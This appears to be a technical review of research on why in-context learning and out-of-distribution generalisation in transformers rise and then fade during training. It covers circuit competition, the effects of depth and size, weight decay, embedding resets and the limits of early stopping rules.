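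The integral grew approximately as K^0.7, so the theory predicts that the threshold for K grows as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The researchers then measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer. If the prompt is twice as long, the model needs about 2.7 times as many items before it learns in context. The predicted and measured exponents are close even though the 0.7 came from MLPs without an attention layer.

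#### How the winner can fade

Nguyen and Reddy also explain how in-context learning can fade. Once it has formed, the loss is approximately

c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

where c₃ falls as the MLP memorises and λ is the strength of a penalty on large values of w. Before the MLP has learned anything, c₃ is about 1. The small factor e^(−w) slows further memorising, but doesn't stop it.

The loss is lowest when we^w = c₃/λ. If λ is 0.001 and c₃ is 1, the best w is about 5.2 and attention strongly affects the answer. When c₃ has fallen to 0.001, the best w is only 0.57, and at 0.00001 it is about 0.01. The penalty on w stays the same while attention has less left to contribute, so its influence shrinks almost to nothing.

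Without the penalty, w would keep growing and the ability would last. In the one-layer transformer, in-context learning faded only when the researchers penalised the weights in the attention layer more heavily than those in the MLP. But weight decay can't explain transience in general, because Carroll and colleagues saw transience in linear regression without weight decay. In that setting, the memorising and general solutions give different answers to a new task, so performance suffers as soon as the model gives more weight to the memorising one. In the label task, the two outputs add up, so something else has to weaken attention before performance suffers.

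### How long the induction head lasts

In the Markov-chain models, the induction head forms first if K is above K₁*, but the model can still lower its training loss by memorising. Gibson and colleagues measured the time between the sudden formation of the induction head and the point where the training loss fell below that of an ideal 2-Gen predictor. A model cannot get below that level without using knowledge of the training chains. (A later section considers this loss floor as a signal for when to stop.)

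The interval grew with the number of chains, approximately in proportion to

(K₂* − K)⁻²

with K₂* at about 7,000. With 1,000 training chains, K is 6,000 below the threshold. With 4,000 chains the gap is half as large, so the interval should be four times as long. With 6,000 chains the gap is only 1,000, a sixth of the original, and the interval should be 36 times as long. The fitted curve also includes an offset, so these ratios apply only to the part that grows without limit. Above 7,000 chains, the researchers expect the model to keep generalising indefinitely.

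No one can observe K₂* directly, since a model that still generalises might begin to memorise in a longer run. The figure of 7,000 comes from fitting the curve to median times over four seeds. The researchers got a similar value by measuring how many chains the models memorised. They counted a chain as memorised if the model beat the ideal 2-Gen predictor on it by at least a small margin. With more than about 256 chains, the models memorised only some of them, and the memorised fraction fell steadily as K increased. If that trend continued, the fraction would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

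Gibson and colleagues attribute K₂* to a limit on what the recognition circuit can store and retrieve. They tested this in a simplified network that could encode pairs, average the codes and decode the result, but could not form an induction head. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the threshold by a factor of about ten, while changing the depth of the encoder made almost no difference. A longer task vector raised the threshold, approximately exponentially as long as the vector had fewer than 100 numbers, the size of a full transition table. Recognising a chain therefore seems fairly easy for such a network, but retrieving the right probabilities for it seems harder.

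This is causal evidence about the stripped-down network, and it makes a storage limit plausible in the full transformer. It also supports Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that some of their models kept generalising because they were too small to store all the tasks accurately. If so, the number of tasks needed for lasting generalisation would depend on the network, and 7,000 would not be a general threshold.

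Learning speed determines whether an induction head appears at all. Once one has appeared, storage limits determine whether memorising can eventually replace it.

### Replacing one strategy while keeping half the circuit

Some of the researchers who ran the 2023 experiments on handwritten characters later studied the replacement in more detail. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The model learned 12,800 characters. Each prompt contained two labelled images and an unlabelled image of the same character as one of them.

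The model eventually used its weights to decide which of the labels in the prompt belonged to the character, a strategy Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). This was not pure recall, since the model was right only 0.08 per cent of the time when the correct label was missing from the prompt. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the model chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time.

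Both strategies use the second attention layer in almost the same way. It searches for the label whose accompanying information matches the unlabelled image, then copies that label to the output. The strategies differ in what the first layer supplies:

- With in-context learning, each label position copies information from the image before it. This is an induction head, and the second layer finds the label that follows the matching image.
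- With CIWL, each label position attends mainly to itself. The researchers believe that the first layer turns the label into something like a typical image of its character, although they could not verify this directly.

To find out where the change happens, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints of the same training run. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. The final second layer could therefore still do in-context learning when paired with an earlier first layer. When they froze the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the balance between the strategies also stayed the same. These experiments show that the change happens in the first layer.

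The reverse happens in the Markov-chain models, where the first attention layer does the same job in both circuits and the second changes. Both networks keep part of the old circuit, but there doesn't seem to be a general rule about which part.

#### How the slower strategy helps the faster one

The shared second layer may also explain why in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data where labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could work. The network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the fully trained second layer from an ordinary run, kept fixed.

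That second layer might have been useful only because it had once been part of an induction head, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a run in which only CIWL could work. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences into that run still helped. Earlier and later ones did not, presumably because the earlier layers were unfinished and the later ones too specialised. In-context learning therefore benefits from a component that the network is also developing for CIWL. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

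CIWL, the final strategy, does not seem to depend on in-context learning. When the researchers prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but CIWL developed much as usual.

### A minimal model, and data that made in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues condensed these findings into a model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, which learn by gradient descent on the loss

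(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

Starred vectors are the target values. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all its vectors are right. Both strategies use b and c, which represent the second attention layer. In-context learning also uses a, while CIWL uses d, and these two vectors represent alternative uses of the first layer.

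Because the two errors multiply each other, learning either strategy reduces the loss. In-context learning forms first, since a has 20 entries and d has 160. When the constant μ is positive, in-context learning cannot bring its own factor to zero, so the model can still reduce the loss by learning d. Once d has formed, the final term penalises keeping both a and d, so a shrinks to zero and in-context learning disappears. If μ is zero, the faster strategy can bring the loss to zero by itself, and the slower one never takes over.

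The researchers wrote competition into the model's final term, so the model's rise and fall is not independent evidence of competition. Two other results are more informative. In the model, CIWL had a brief setback as in-context learning formed, and the researchers then found a similar setback in the real transformer's loss. The model also suggested that in-context learning would last if it could match CIWL's eventual accuracy, which the researchers could test by changing the data.

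In the original data, in-context learning had to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas CIWL could match a drawing to a fixed label. Making the labelled image identical to the unlabelled one removed in-context learning's disadvantage. CIWL remained available and was no harder to learn, because each character still had 20 images. With this change, in-context learning appeared and stayed.

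With a similar change, in-context learning showed no sign of declining in the 12-block models from the 2023 experiments. That result is less conclusive, because in-context learning had only partly faded by the end of the comparison run. The small-model results also depended on the architecture. Two-layer models needed a particular type of position encoding to learn in context. When the researchers added MLPs and used only five images per character, in-context learning faded and later returned, so a decline in a single run may not be permanent.

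### Do the circuits really compete?

He et al. suggested that competition between circuits likely caused the rise and fall of out-of-distribution generalisation in modular arithmetic. The later experiments support some meanings of "competition" better than others.

There is good evidence that one circuit can prevent another from forming. Gibson and colleagues moved K₁* by changing the speed of each circuit. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning did not emerge if they switched to their standard data after CIWL had fully formed. But the effect may be one-sided, because CIWL did not develop noticeably faster when the researchers blocked in-context learning, as it should have if in-context learning had been holding it back.

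The evidence about the later replacement is weaker. In the character task, exchanging layers between checkpoints showed where the change happened, and the matched images showed that it depended on the data. In the Markov-chain models, the researchers only observed that the second attention layer stopped matching as the output moved towards 2-Mem. The same correlation would appear if the induction head faded for some other reason and the recognition circuit took over afterwards. A more direct test would be to let an induction head form, then block only the recognition circuit and continue training. If the induction head survived, that would be much stronger evidence that the recognition circuit normally displaces it.

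Transience also does not require an induction head. Nguyen and Reddy saw in-context learning fade in a one-layer model that did not need one, and Dragutinović and colleagues' one-block classifier also lost its ability on new tasks. These cases rule out induction heads as a general cause, but not competition between other circuits. Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks are a stronger counterexample, because their ability faded without any competing circuits.

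The same encoder-pool-decoder design can also either memorise or generalise, depending on the number of training chains. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence, which made an induction head impossible, but all four phases still appeared when the model's width was around 100 or more. They do not report whether generalisation was transient in these models. If it was, the change would have happened within a single type of circuit.

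It is therefore safer to say that training eventually favours a solution that performs better on the training tasks. In some transformers, that solution uses a separate circuit, which can block or displace the general one. In other networks, out-of-distribution generalisation rises and falls in the same way without competition between circuits.

Nobody appears to have tried these interventions on He and colleagues' six-block models. A natural first experiment would be to swap blocks between the final checkpoint and the one with the best accuracy on held-out rules. If one or two blocks from the earlier checkpoint restored the final network's accuracy on those rules, most of the mechanism for Modular Regression would still be present in the final network. If they didn't, training may have dismantled it.

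## Is depth the cause?

Models with a single block can also gain and then lose the ability to solve new tasks, so depth is not a general cause of transience. Depth may still contribute in modular arithmetic, where the deepest models showed the clearest decline. But those models also had three times as many weights as the shallowest ones, and nobody appears to have tracked how this ability rises and falls at different depths with the number of weights held fixed.

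### The case for depth

With 256 training rules, He and colleagues saw the clearest decline in six-block models and a weaker one in four-block models. The two-block models reportedly solved held-out rules without first generalising in-distribution.

He and colleagues explain these differences by capacity, roughly how much a network can store and compute. In their account, two blocks provide too little, six provide so much that the model tends towards memorising, and four strike a better balance. An intermediate depth could plausibly be best, and a later section describes small transformers trained on grammatical tasks where this was also the case. But the explanation is hard to test without a separate measure of capacity, because one could say that whichever depth did best had the right amount.

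### What else changed with depth

All the models had a width of 512, so each extra block added about 3.1 million weights. The blocks contained about 6.3 million weights in total at depth two, 12.6 million at depth four and 18.9 million at depth six. Comparing these models therefore can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of size.

The training settings may also have suited some depths better than others, because He and colleagues tuned them only on two-block models. To help the settings carry over, they gave the last layer of each MLP smaller starting weights in deeper models, with a typical size of about 0.006 for six blocks compared with 0.01 for two. The deeper models trained well, but the timing of a later decline could still depend on the settings, especially weight decay, which affects how long in-context learning lasts in other tasks.

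Every run ended at 200,000 steps. If shallower models learn more slowly, their out-of-distribution generalisation might have declined after that point. The learning rate had also fallen to a tenth of its maximum by then, which would have slowed any late change.

Some evidence suggests that depth affects learning speed. *Facts in Stats* (2025) compares transformers with one, four and ten blocks on synthetic sequences that combine facts with statistical patterns. Data diversity and training time had the same effects at every depth, but the deeper models were more accurate after any given number of steps. The paper's out-of-distribution tests include recalling facts in unfamiliar contexts, which differs from solving held-out tasks, but the result still shows why comparing depths after the same number of steps can mislead.

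The range of training-rule counts over which generalisation is transient may also shift with depth. At the end of training, the two-block model could learn held-out rules from the prompt if it had been trained on 512 rules, but not if it had been trained on 256. If its generalisation is transient only between these numbers, testing just 256 and 512 would miss it.

The evidence that deeper models use a better algorithm has a similar problem, because the deeper model also had more data. The four-block model that combined examples through Modular Regression trained on 80 per cent of the inputs, with 1,536 sequences per step. The two-block model, which mostly used Ratio Matching, trained on 60 per cent, with the standard 1,024 sequences per step. Even so, depth may well explain most of the difference.

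### Depth and width in the character task

In-context learning faded at every depth Singh and colleagues tried in their 2023 experiments on handwritten characters. They found no clear trend with depth in the height or timing of the peak, and accuracy fell at roughly similar rates afterwards. The 18-block model had a lower peak than the 12-block model.

Each setting was run with only two random seeds, so a small effect could have been missed. The deeper models were also larger, as in the arithmetic experiment, but this matters less when there is no consistent effect to explain. Depth and size could still have had opposite effects that cancelled out, though nothing in the results suggests this.

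Width made more difference. Singh and colleagues widened the residual stream, the list of numbers that represents each token and carries information between blocks. Wider models had higher peaks and slower declines. They suggest that the circuits for in-context learning and for recalling stored labels compete for space in the residual stream, so widening it reduces the competition.

To test whether wider models decline more slowly simply because they are better at in-context learning, the researchers trained some models on data that only in-context learning could solve and others on data that only recall could. Extra width consistently improved recall but not in-context learning. This makes the slower decline more surprising, because wider models took longer to eventually switch to recall even though they were better at it.

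Another possible explanation is that a wider model can compare characters more precisely. The standard model had eight attention heads and a width of 64, so each head compared characters using only eight numbers. More precise comparisons would reduce the disadvantage of in-context learning. The separate training runs are evidence against this explanation, but an improvement too small to change accuracy could still lower the loss and delay the switch.

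### Transience without depth

Wurgaft and colleagues found transience in a one-block transformer trained on the urn problem. This adds to the one-block and two-block examples in earlier sections, and to Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks, which have no stack of blocks.

Turnbull and Simon argue that the general solution is an unfinished memorising solution. If they are right, depth could affect how quickly and how closely a network can fit its training tasks without causing the rise and fall in out-of-distribution generalisation.

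### Does extra capacity help or harm?

The capacity argument can lead to opposite predictions. If a small network cannot learn the memorising solution, extra capacity makes it learnable, so generalisation is less likely to last. If the memorising and generalising solutions compete for capacity, extra capacity lets them coexist, so generalisation should last longer.

The results of He and colleagues fit the first prediction, at least from four blocks to six. Raventós and colleagues' linear regression experiments also give it some support, since the smaller four-block model needed far fewer training tasks than the eight-block model before it favoured the general solution. Singh and colleagues' results with wider models fit the second prediction.

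The effect of extra capacity may depend on which part of the network has it. Wurgaft and colleagues found that larger MLPs favoured memorising in models that all had a token width of 64. A larger MLP gives each position more processing power but does not widen the channel between blocks. So a larger MLP may make tasks easier to memorise, while a wider channel may help two circuits coexist.

Adding blocks at a fixed width is more like enlarging the MLPs, because both add processing power without widening the channel. That would explain why He and colleagues' six-block models memorised more, but not why depth had no consistent effect in the character task, where Singh and colleagues also kept the width fixed.

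The difference may lie in how hard the stored information is to use. In the character task, the model can recognise a character and recall its label without comparing it with the rest of the prompt, so a fairly shallow network may be deep enough. In the arithmetic task, the model must identify which stored rule fits the examples and then apply it to a new input.

### Why storage may not be the limit

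The complete answer tables for 256 rules contain 256 × 841 = 215,296 answers. Each answer is one of 29 numbers and takes log₂ 29 ≈ 4.86 bits, so the tables take up about 1.05 million bits. Even if each weight stored only one bit, the two-block model's 6.3 million weights could hold the tables six times over. Storing only the coefficients would take about 2,500 bits, since each of the 256 pairs (a, b) needs about 9.7 bits.

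Training may not use the weights this efficiently, particularly with strong weight decay. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the two-block model's difficulty lies in using the rules.

To apply a stored rule to an input left out of training, the model has to calculate ax + by modulo 29, because it has no stored answer to look up. This requires addition, and He and colleagues found that the two-block model could barely add. Ratio Matching needs only multiplication, and it works just as well on held-out rules as on training rules.

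This would explain why two-block models might skip in-distribution generalisation and generalise directly to held-out rules. They can implement Ratio Matching, which works for any rule, but they mostly lack an ability that the memorising solution requires. No good memorising solution would then replace Ratio Matching later in training, so generalisation to held-out rules would not fade in the same way.

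If this is right, transience needs a minimum depth that depends on the task. One block is enough for the urn problem, where the model only has to compare colour counts with the urns it has stored. Gibson and colleagues regard two blocks as the minimum for showing all four phases on Markov chains. Modular arithmetic may need three or four blocks, but He and colleagues did not train a three-block model. Nobody has directly tested the idea that the minimum depth depends on the task.

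Once a model has the minimum depth, more processing steps could also help it memorise more tasks. Gibson and colleagues' simplified network could memorise more chains with a deeper decoder, but the extra layer was inside an MLP, so this is only indirect evidence about adding whole transformer blocks.

### When extra blocks help

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares shallow and deep transformers more fairly, though it doesn't study transience. It fixes the total amount of information that a model can pool across the examples in a prompt. If each of a deep model's L blocks can pool d numbers, the one-block model can pool all dL numbers at once.

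For linear regression with tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the deeper model has no advantage in their theory. Each pooled number acts as a measurement of the hidden task vector. The remaining uncertainty depends on which directions the model measures, not on the results, so the model can choose all the directions in advance.

Depth helps when an early result changes what the model should measure next. Raj and Reddy illustrate this with tasks at the ends of a branching tree. A tree with eight endpoints has seven branching points, each with its own direction to measure, but the path to any one endpoint passes through only three. A three-block model can measure the direction at the top, follow the right branch and measure again at each of the next two points. A one-block model also gets three measurements, but all three have to be set before any result shows which branch to follow.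 The researchers trained transformers with a simplified form of attention, and the results matched their theory's quantitative predictions.

This suggests one way depth could favour memorising. The general solution to linear regression assumes that tasks come from a Gaussian, and depth does not help in that case. The memorising solution chooses from a finite list of tasks, as the tree model does. Extra blocks might therefore help the model narrow down the list without improving the general solution.

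But this is an extrapolation from Raj and Reddy's results. Randomly chosen training tasks don't form a tree, so narrowing them down in stages may help much less. The theory also bounds how much information the examples pool, but doesn't account for how hard the calculations are. In modular arithmetic, extra blocks seem to help with the general solution, since the four-block model was much better at combining examples than the two-block model.

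### An experiment to separate depth from size

He and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. Keeping the width at 512 and changing only the size of the MLPs' hidden layer gives three models with the same number of weights:

| Blocks | Hidden units in each MLP | Weights in the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,192 | 18.9 million |
| 4 | 3,584 | 18.9 million |
| 6 | 2,048, as in the original | 18.9 million |

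The original two-block model, with 2,048 hidden units and 6.3 million weights, would show the effect of size at a fixed depth. A six-block model cannot be shrunk to the same size at this width, because its attention layers alone would use all 6.3 million weights.

Researchers would need to tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each model, and test several numbers of tasks between 128 and 1,024 in case the transient range shifts. They should also use more than three seeds and train well beyond 200,000 steps. Comparing models at equal training loss, as well as after equal numbers of steps, would help to distinguish differences in training speed from differences in the final solution.

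The possible results would point to different causes:

- If only the deeper models declined, depth would matter beyond its effect on size. This is what we would expect if two blocks can't apply stored rules to new inputs.
- If the enlarged two-block model declined but the original did not, the extra MLP capacity would be enough to cause the decline.
- If every model declined but the shallower ones did so later, depth would mainly affect speed, and the original two-block runs may have ended too early.

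The match would still be imperfect, because the six-block model would have three times as many attention weights as the two-block model. A second set of models could keep the original ratio of attention to MLP weights by using a width of about 887 for two blocks and 627 for four. Those models would differ in the width of the channel between blocks, which may slow the decline. But if both sets showed the same effect of depth, neither the channel's width nor the ratio of attention to MLP weights would be likely to explain it.

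## Can training be changed so that the generalisation lasts?

In the handwritten-character task, a moderate penalty on large weights kept in-context learning from fading for as long as researchers trained the models, but those models stored almost nothing in their weights. Most changes to the training data only delayed the decline. Periodically erasing part of the network preserved a narrower ability, handling unfamiliar symbols. The six-block arithmetic models trained by He and colleagues already used a weight penalty and still lost their ability on held-out rules, so the penalty doesn't always work.

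### A penalty on large weights

L2 regularisation changes what the network minimises from the loss alone to

loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Singh and colleagues tried a range of values for λ in their 2023 experiments. As λ increased, in-context learning declined more gradually, until accuracy stayed level after its peak. But when λ was above 0.0001, the decline returned.

Models that kept in-context learning showed little or no in-weights learning. At some penalty strengths, recall of stored labels rose slightly and then faded, so recall had become the transient ability. At strengths above 0.0001, recall never appeared. The total training loss also levelled off at a higher value instead of continuing to fall, although that total includes the penalty.

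The researchers then penalised one part of the network at a time. In-context learning faded less when they penalised the MLPs or the network that encodes the images, but not when they penalised only the attention layers. This fits other evidence that MLPs hold much of what a transformer memorises, while in-context learning depends on attention to find the matching character. It also agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer model, where in-context learning faded only when attention had the heavier penalty.

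### Why a penalty could favour the general solution

Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights overall than recall does. This could decide which solution has the lower total loss. To use invented numbers, suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.002 but adds 50 to the sum of squared weights. Memorising still gives the lower total when λ is 0.00001, because the penalty rises by only 0.0005, but when λ is 0.0001 the penalty rises by 0.005 and the general solution has the lower total.

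A much larger λ would remove the general solution too. If that solution has squared weights adding up to 1,000 and lowers the loss by 2, any λ above 0.002 makes the penalty on those weights larger than the reduction in loss, so training favours having neither solution. The penalty therefore helps only within a limited range of λ.

In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, further training eventually outweighs the preference for simplicity. An L2 penalty, by contrast, keeps the same weight relative to the average loss no matter how long training lasts. If the general solution has the lower sum of loss and penalty, more training doesn't change that, so a penalty could in principle prevent the decline rather than just delay it.

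Turnbull and Simon view the general solution as an unfinished memorising solution. If they are right, another possible explanation is that a penalty simply prevents the model from finishing the memorising solution. The penalty would then have the same effect as early stopping without ending the run. The higher plateau in Singh and colleagues' training loss is compatible with both explanations.

### The arithmetic models already had weight decay

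He and colleagues used a weight decay of 2.0. This can't be compared directly with a penalty of 0.0001, because the two numbers enter the calculation at different points and are on different scales.

He and colleagues trained with AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient:

new weight = weight − η × (scaled gradient) − η × λ × weight

Here η is the learning rate. At its maximum of 0.00015, a decay of 2.0 removes 0.03 per cent of each weight per step.

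Singh and colleagues added the penalty to the loss and trained with Adam. The penalty adds 2λ × weight to each weight's gradient, and Adam divides the whole gradient by g, its recent typical size for that weight. When the penalty is a small part of the gradient, it acts roughly like an AdamW decay of 2λ/g. For λ = 0.0001, this is 0.02 if g is 0.01, and 2.0 if g is 0.0001. Across this illustrative range of gradient sizes, Singh and colleagues' penalty could have been weaker than He and colleagues' or just as strong. Its strength also varied between weights, with the greatest effect on those with small gradients.

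The objection still has some merit, because a weight decay of 2.0 was strong in He and colleagues' setting. Over their full learning-rate schedule, it would shrink a weight that received no other updates by a factor of about e³³. The memorising solution survived only because gradients from the training loss kept restoring its weights.

One possible reason is that the general solution does not have smaller weights than the memorising one. Memorising requires only a short list of 256 coefficient pairs, and both solutions need circuits for modular arithmetic. Another possible reason is that a weight decay of 2.0 is outside the useful range for six-block models. He et al. compared decays of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 only in two-block models. Repeating that comparison in six-block models, with separate penalties for the MLPs and attention layers, would test both possibilities.

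### How strong the penalty is, and when it acts

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, measured such a band in two-block transformers. The task has 16 keys and eight symbols, and each symbol stands for a fixed reshuffling of the keys. Given a key and two symbols, the model must apply both reshufflings in order. Training covered 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols, and the OOD test used the other 19, so it tested new combinations of familiar reshufflings.

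Without weight decay, accuracy on the new pairs was 13 to 17 per cent. With a decay of 0.001, it reached 90 per cent, but at 0.003 and above it fell back to the no-decay level for most sizes of starting weights. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also reports failures with both too little and too much decay.

In Ali's simplified mathematical model, memorising needs a separate table of weights for every pair of symbols, while the general method needs only two shared tables. With 64 pairs, memorising needs 32 times as many weights, so a penalty on weights could fall more heavily on memorising, at least in this task.

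Ali also switched the decay on for only part of a 20,000-step run, at four times the strength so that the total stayed the same:

| When weight decay was on | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 73.5% |
| Whole run, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

The late window is the most relevant to transience because if a penalty restores generalisation after a model has memorised its training pairs, it must favour the general solution and not just slow the move away from it. However, Ali's paper contradicts itself on this result. The introduction gives the accuracy for the same window as 15 per cent, and the theory predicts that late decay will fail.

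The experiment also involves the reverse of transience, because in Ali's theory the model memorises first and develops the general method later. It shows how a penalty can help a model leave a memorising solution, but not whether a penalty can keep a model from entering one.

Two further results limit what we can infer about deeper arithmetic models. With four blocks, decay in the middle of training gave only 46 to 54 per cent accuracy, and results varied more between seeds. When Ali trained models to grok modular arithmetic, a well-tuned constant decay worked about five times faster than decay limited to one period.

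### More classes, more variation and uneven frequencies

Singh and colleagues also changed the training data, this time without the penalty. Increasing the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 raised peak in-context learning accuracy and slowed, but did not prevent, the later decline.

Increasing the number of images of each character from 10 to 15 and then 20 raised the peak but made the subsequent decline steeper. A larger increase, from 20 to 160 images of each of 1,600 characters, lowered the peak. To compare adding images with adding characters, Singh and colleagues built two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. The dataset with more characters gave a higher peak and a gentler decline. The researchers suggest that this may be because each character appears less often, which would give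 the model fewer opportunities to store its label.

They then made some characters more common than others, using a Zipf distribution in which the frequency of the character ranked x is proportional to x^(−α). All characters are equally common when α = 0, and larger values make the data more uneven. In-context learning peaked much later and declined slowly with α = 1, but never appeared with α = 2.

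How often each character is drawn helps to explain the difference. With 1,600 characters and α = 1, the most common character accounts for about 13 per cent of draws, and hundreds of others are so rare that the model takes a long time to store their labels. With α = 2, the ten most common characters account for about 94 per cent of draws, so a model can do well by storing a handful of labels.

A model trained on moderately uneven data and stopped at the right time had also learned common characters in its weights but could still read the labels of rare ones from the prompt. However, Singh and colleagues think that more characters and moderate skew only postpone the decline and do not prevent it. Greater width had a similar effect.

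A change to the data is more likely to prevent the decline if it removes the advantage of memorising. Singh and colleagues removed it in 2025 by making the labelled image identical to the unlabelled one, and Turnbull and Simon did so by removing higher-order statistics from the training tasks. With more tasks or more inputs, He and colleagues' four-block models showed no decline within 200,000 steps, but the runs were too short to show whether the decline was prevented or only delayed.

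### Erasing embeddings during training

Anand and colleagues tested another approach, active forgetting, which replaces all the token embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals. These resets prevent the embeddings from building up lasting information about particular words, so the model has to rely on the words' positions in the prompt.

One experiment used a six-block model trained on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The model had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective and then copy words in the right order. With ordinary training, it could do this for random embeddings early on but later lost the ability. With resets every 1,000 steps, accuracy on new random embeddings became nearly perfect and stayed that way until the end of training, however uneven the word frequencies were.

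Active forgetting also eliminated any preference for stored information about words. Performance dropped after every reset, and on one highly skewed dataset the model took almost 60,000 steps to start relying on context for common words.

Temporary forgetting reduces this drawback by stopping the resets partway through training. The model can then store information about common words while continuing to use context for rare and unseen ones. Anand and colleagues got this combination in the artificial-language model and in a four-block model that predicted labels from the prompt. If the resets stopped too early, the ability to use context lasted only in some runs. The researchers searched over both the reset interval and the stopping point for settings that worked.

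The GPT-2 experiment described earlier used a version of this method that restored the original embeddings after every step. Accuracy on syllogisms with ordinary tokens fell only from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent.

Anand and colleagues write that regularisation failed to preserve the ability to handle new tokens. Their test was weak, because they appear only to have raised AdamW's weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1. At their learning rate of 0.00005, even 60,000 steps of decay at full strength would shrink a weight that received no other updates by only about a quarter. The decay used by He and colleagues was 60 times stronger per step.

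#### Why unseen symbols become hard to tell apart

A later study gives a better reason to doubt that weight decay would help with new tokens. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-block transformers on logic problems and kept 100 symbols out of the training data. The vectors the models used to output these symbols became almost identical, so the models could hardly tell the unseen symbols apart.

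For ordinary gradient descent, they proved that each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of the penalty, η is the learning rate, r limits the size of the network's final internal output, and p is the highest probability that the model gives to either unseen symbol. As the model fits its training data, p approaches zero and the distance shrinks. If λη is 0.0003, for example, it halves about every 2,300 steps. The models trained with AdamW showed the same collapse, which was worse with stronger weight decay. The penalty that preserved in-context learning in the character task can therefore damage the handling of unseen symbols.

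Resetting the embeddings separates the vectors again, which helps explain why active forgetting works. Lazić and colleagues got reliable results by combining frozen or repeatedly reset embeddings with varied symbols and copy attention, an extra attention head that carries input embeddings directly to the output. Temporary resetting was less reliable because a standard model collapsed once the resets stopped, though models with copy attention mostly avoided this collapse.

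These methods may not suit modular arithmetic. A new word's role can be clear from its position, but a model can't infer from a token's position that it stands for 5. The general solution needs that information, and resetting the embeddings would erase it along with anything they had memorised, while leaving the rules stored in the MLPs intact. A closer equivalent would be to reset or penalise the MLPs, which nobody appears to have tried on held-out arithmetic rules.

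### How these methods compare with early stopping

Singh and colleagues concluded in 2023 that stopping training at the right time was the only effective way they knew to get both in-context and in-weights learning in their models. Temporary forgetting is now an alternative, but only for unfamiliar tokens.

| Method | In-context ability | In-weights ability | Length of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
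| Moderate L2 penalty | Stayed level | Little or none | Up to 50 million steps |
| More characters or moderate skew | Declined later or more slowly | Continued to develop | Up to 50 million steps |
| Active forgetting | Stayed high for unseen tokens | Lost | Tens of thousands of steps |
| Temporary forgetting | Stayed high for unseen tokens, with suitable timing | Kept for common tokens | Tens of thousands of steps |
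| Early stopping | Kept at its level when training stops | Kept only as far as it has developed | No further training needed |

None of these experiments shows that an ability is permanent. The L2 runs come closest, but Singh and colleagues used only two seeds and limited their claim to the timescales they tested. The evidence for temporary forgetting comes from much shorter runs, and Lazić and colleagues' results give a specific reason to keep training after the last reset.

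Early stopping ends training before the generalisation fades, but it gives up any later improvement on the training tasks. It can also be the wrong choice if memorisation develops first. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found that in-context learning faded in the character task when the environment was highly stable, but that models learning to predict sine curves relied on their weights first and on context only later. Stopping the sine-curve models early would leave them in the memorising phase.

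## Why does stopping on ordinary validation data miss the peak?

Most early-stopping rules track a model's score on unseen examples of the tasks it trained on. That score can stay high while the model loses its ability to solve tasks held out of training, so the rule stops too late. In other experiments, the score levelled off long before the model generalised, so the rule stopped too early. Scores on held-out tasks are a better guide, but they require setting tasks aside and are only reliable with enough test prompts.

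### The patience rule

The usual rule is a version of the method that Prechelt described in 1998. In *7.8 Early Stopping*, a set of notes on the textbook *Deep Learning*, it has two settings. One is n, the number of training steps between checks. The other is p, the "patience", which is the number of failed checks to allow before giving up. The rule then works as follows:

1. Train for n steps and measure the error on the validation set.
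2. If the error is the lowest so far, save the weights and reset the count of failed checks to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the count.
4. Repeat until the count reaches p, then return the saved weights instead of the latest ones.

In some versions of early stopping, such as 1cademy's *Patience Criterion*, a check counts as an improvement only if the error has fallen by at least a small amount ε, so tiny gains don't prolong the run.

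For modular arithmetic, an ordinary validation set would combine training rules with new inputs, so it would not test the model on new rules.

### A run that gives no warning

Here are invented figures for a run in which generalisation is transient:

| Step | Accuracy on training tasks, new inputs | Accuracy on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 62% | 20% |
| 40,000 | 84% | 55% |
| 60,000 | 91% | 80% |
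| 80,000 | 94% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 48% |
| 120,000 | 97% | 33% |
| 140,000 | 97% | 25% |
| 160,000 | 97% | 21% |

Suppose a researcher checks accuracy on new inputs every 20,000 steps, with a patience of 2, meaning that training stops after two checks in a row without improvement. Accuracy last improves at step 120,000, so the run stops at step 160,000 and returns the weights from step 120,000. That model solves 33 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 80 per cent at the peak. A longer patience would not help, because the validation score never falls.

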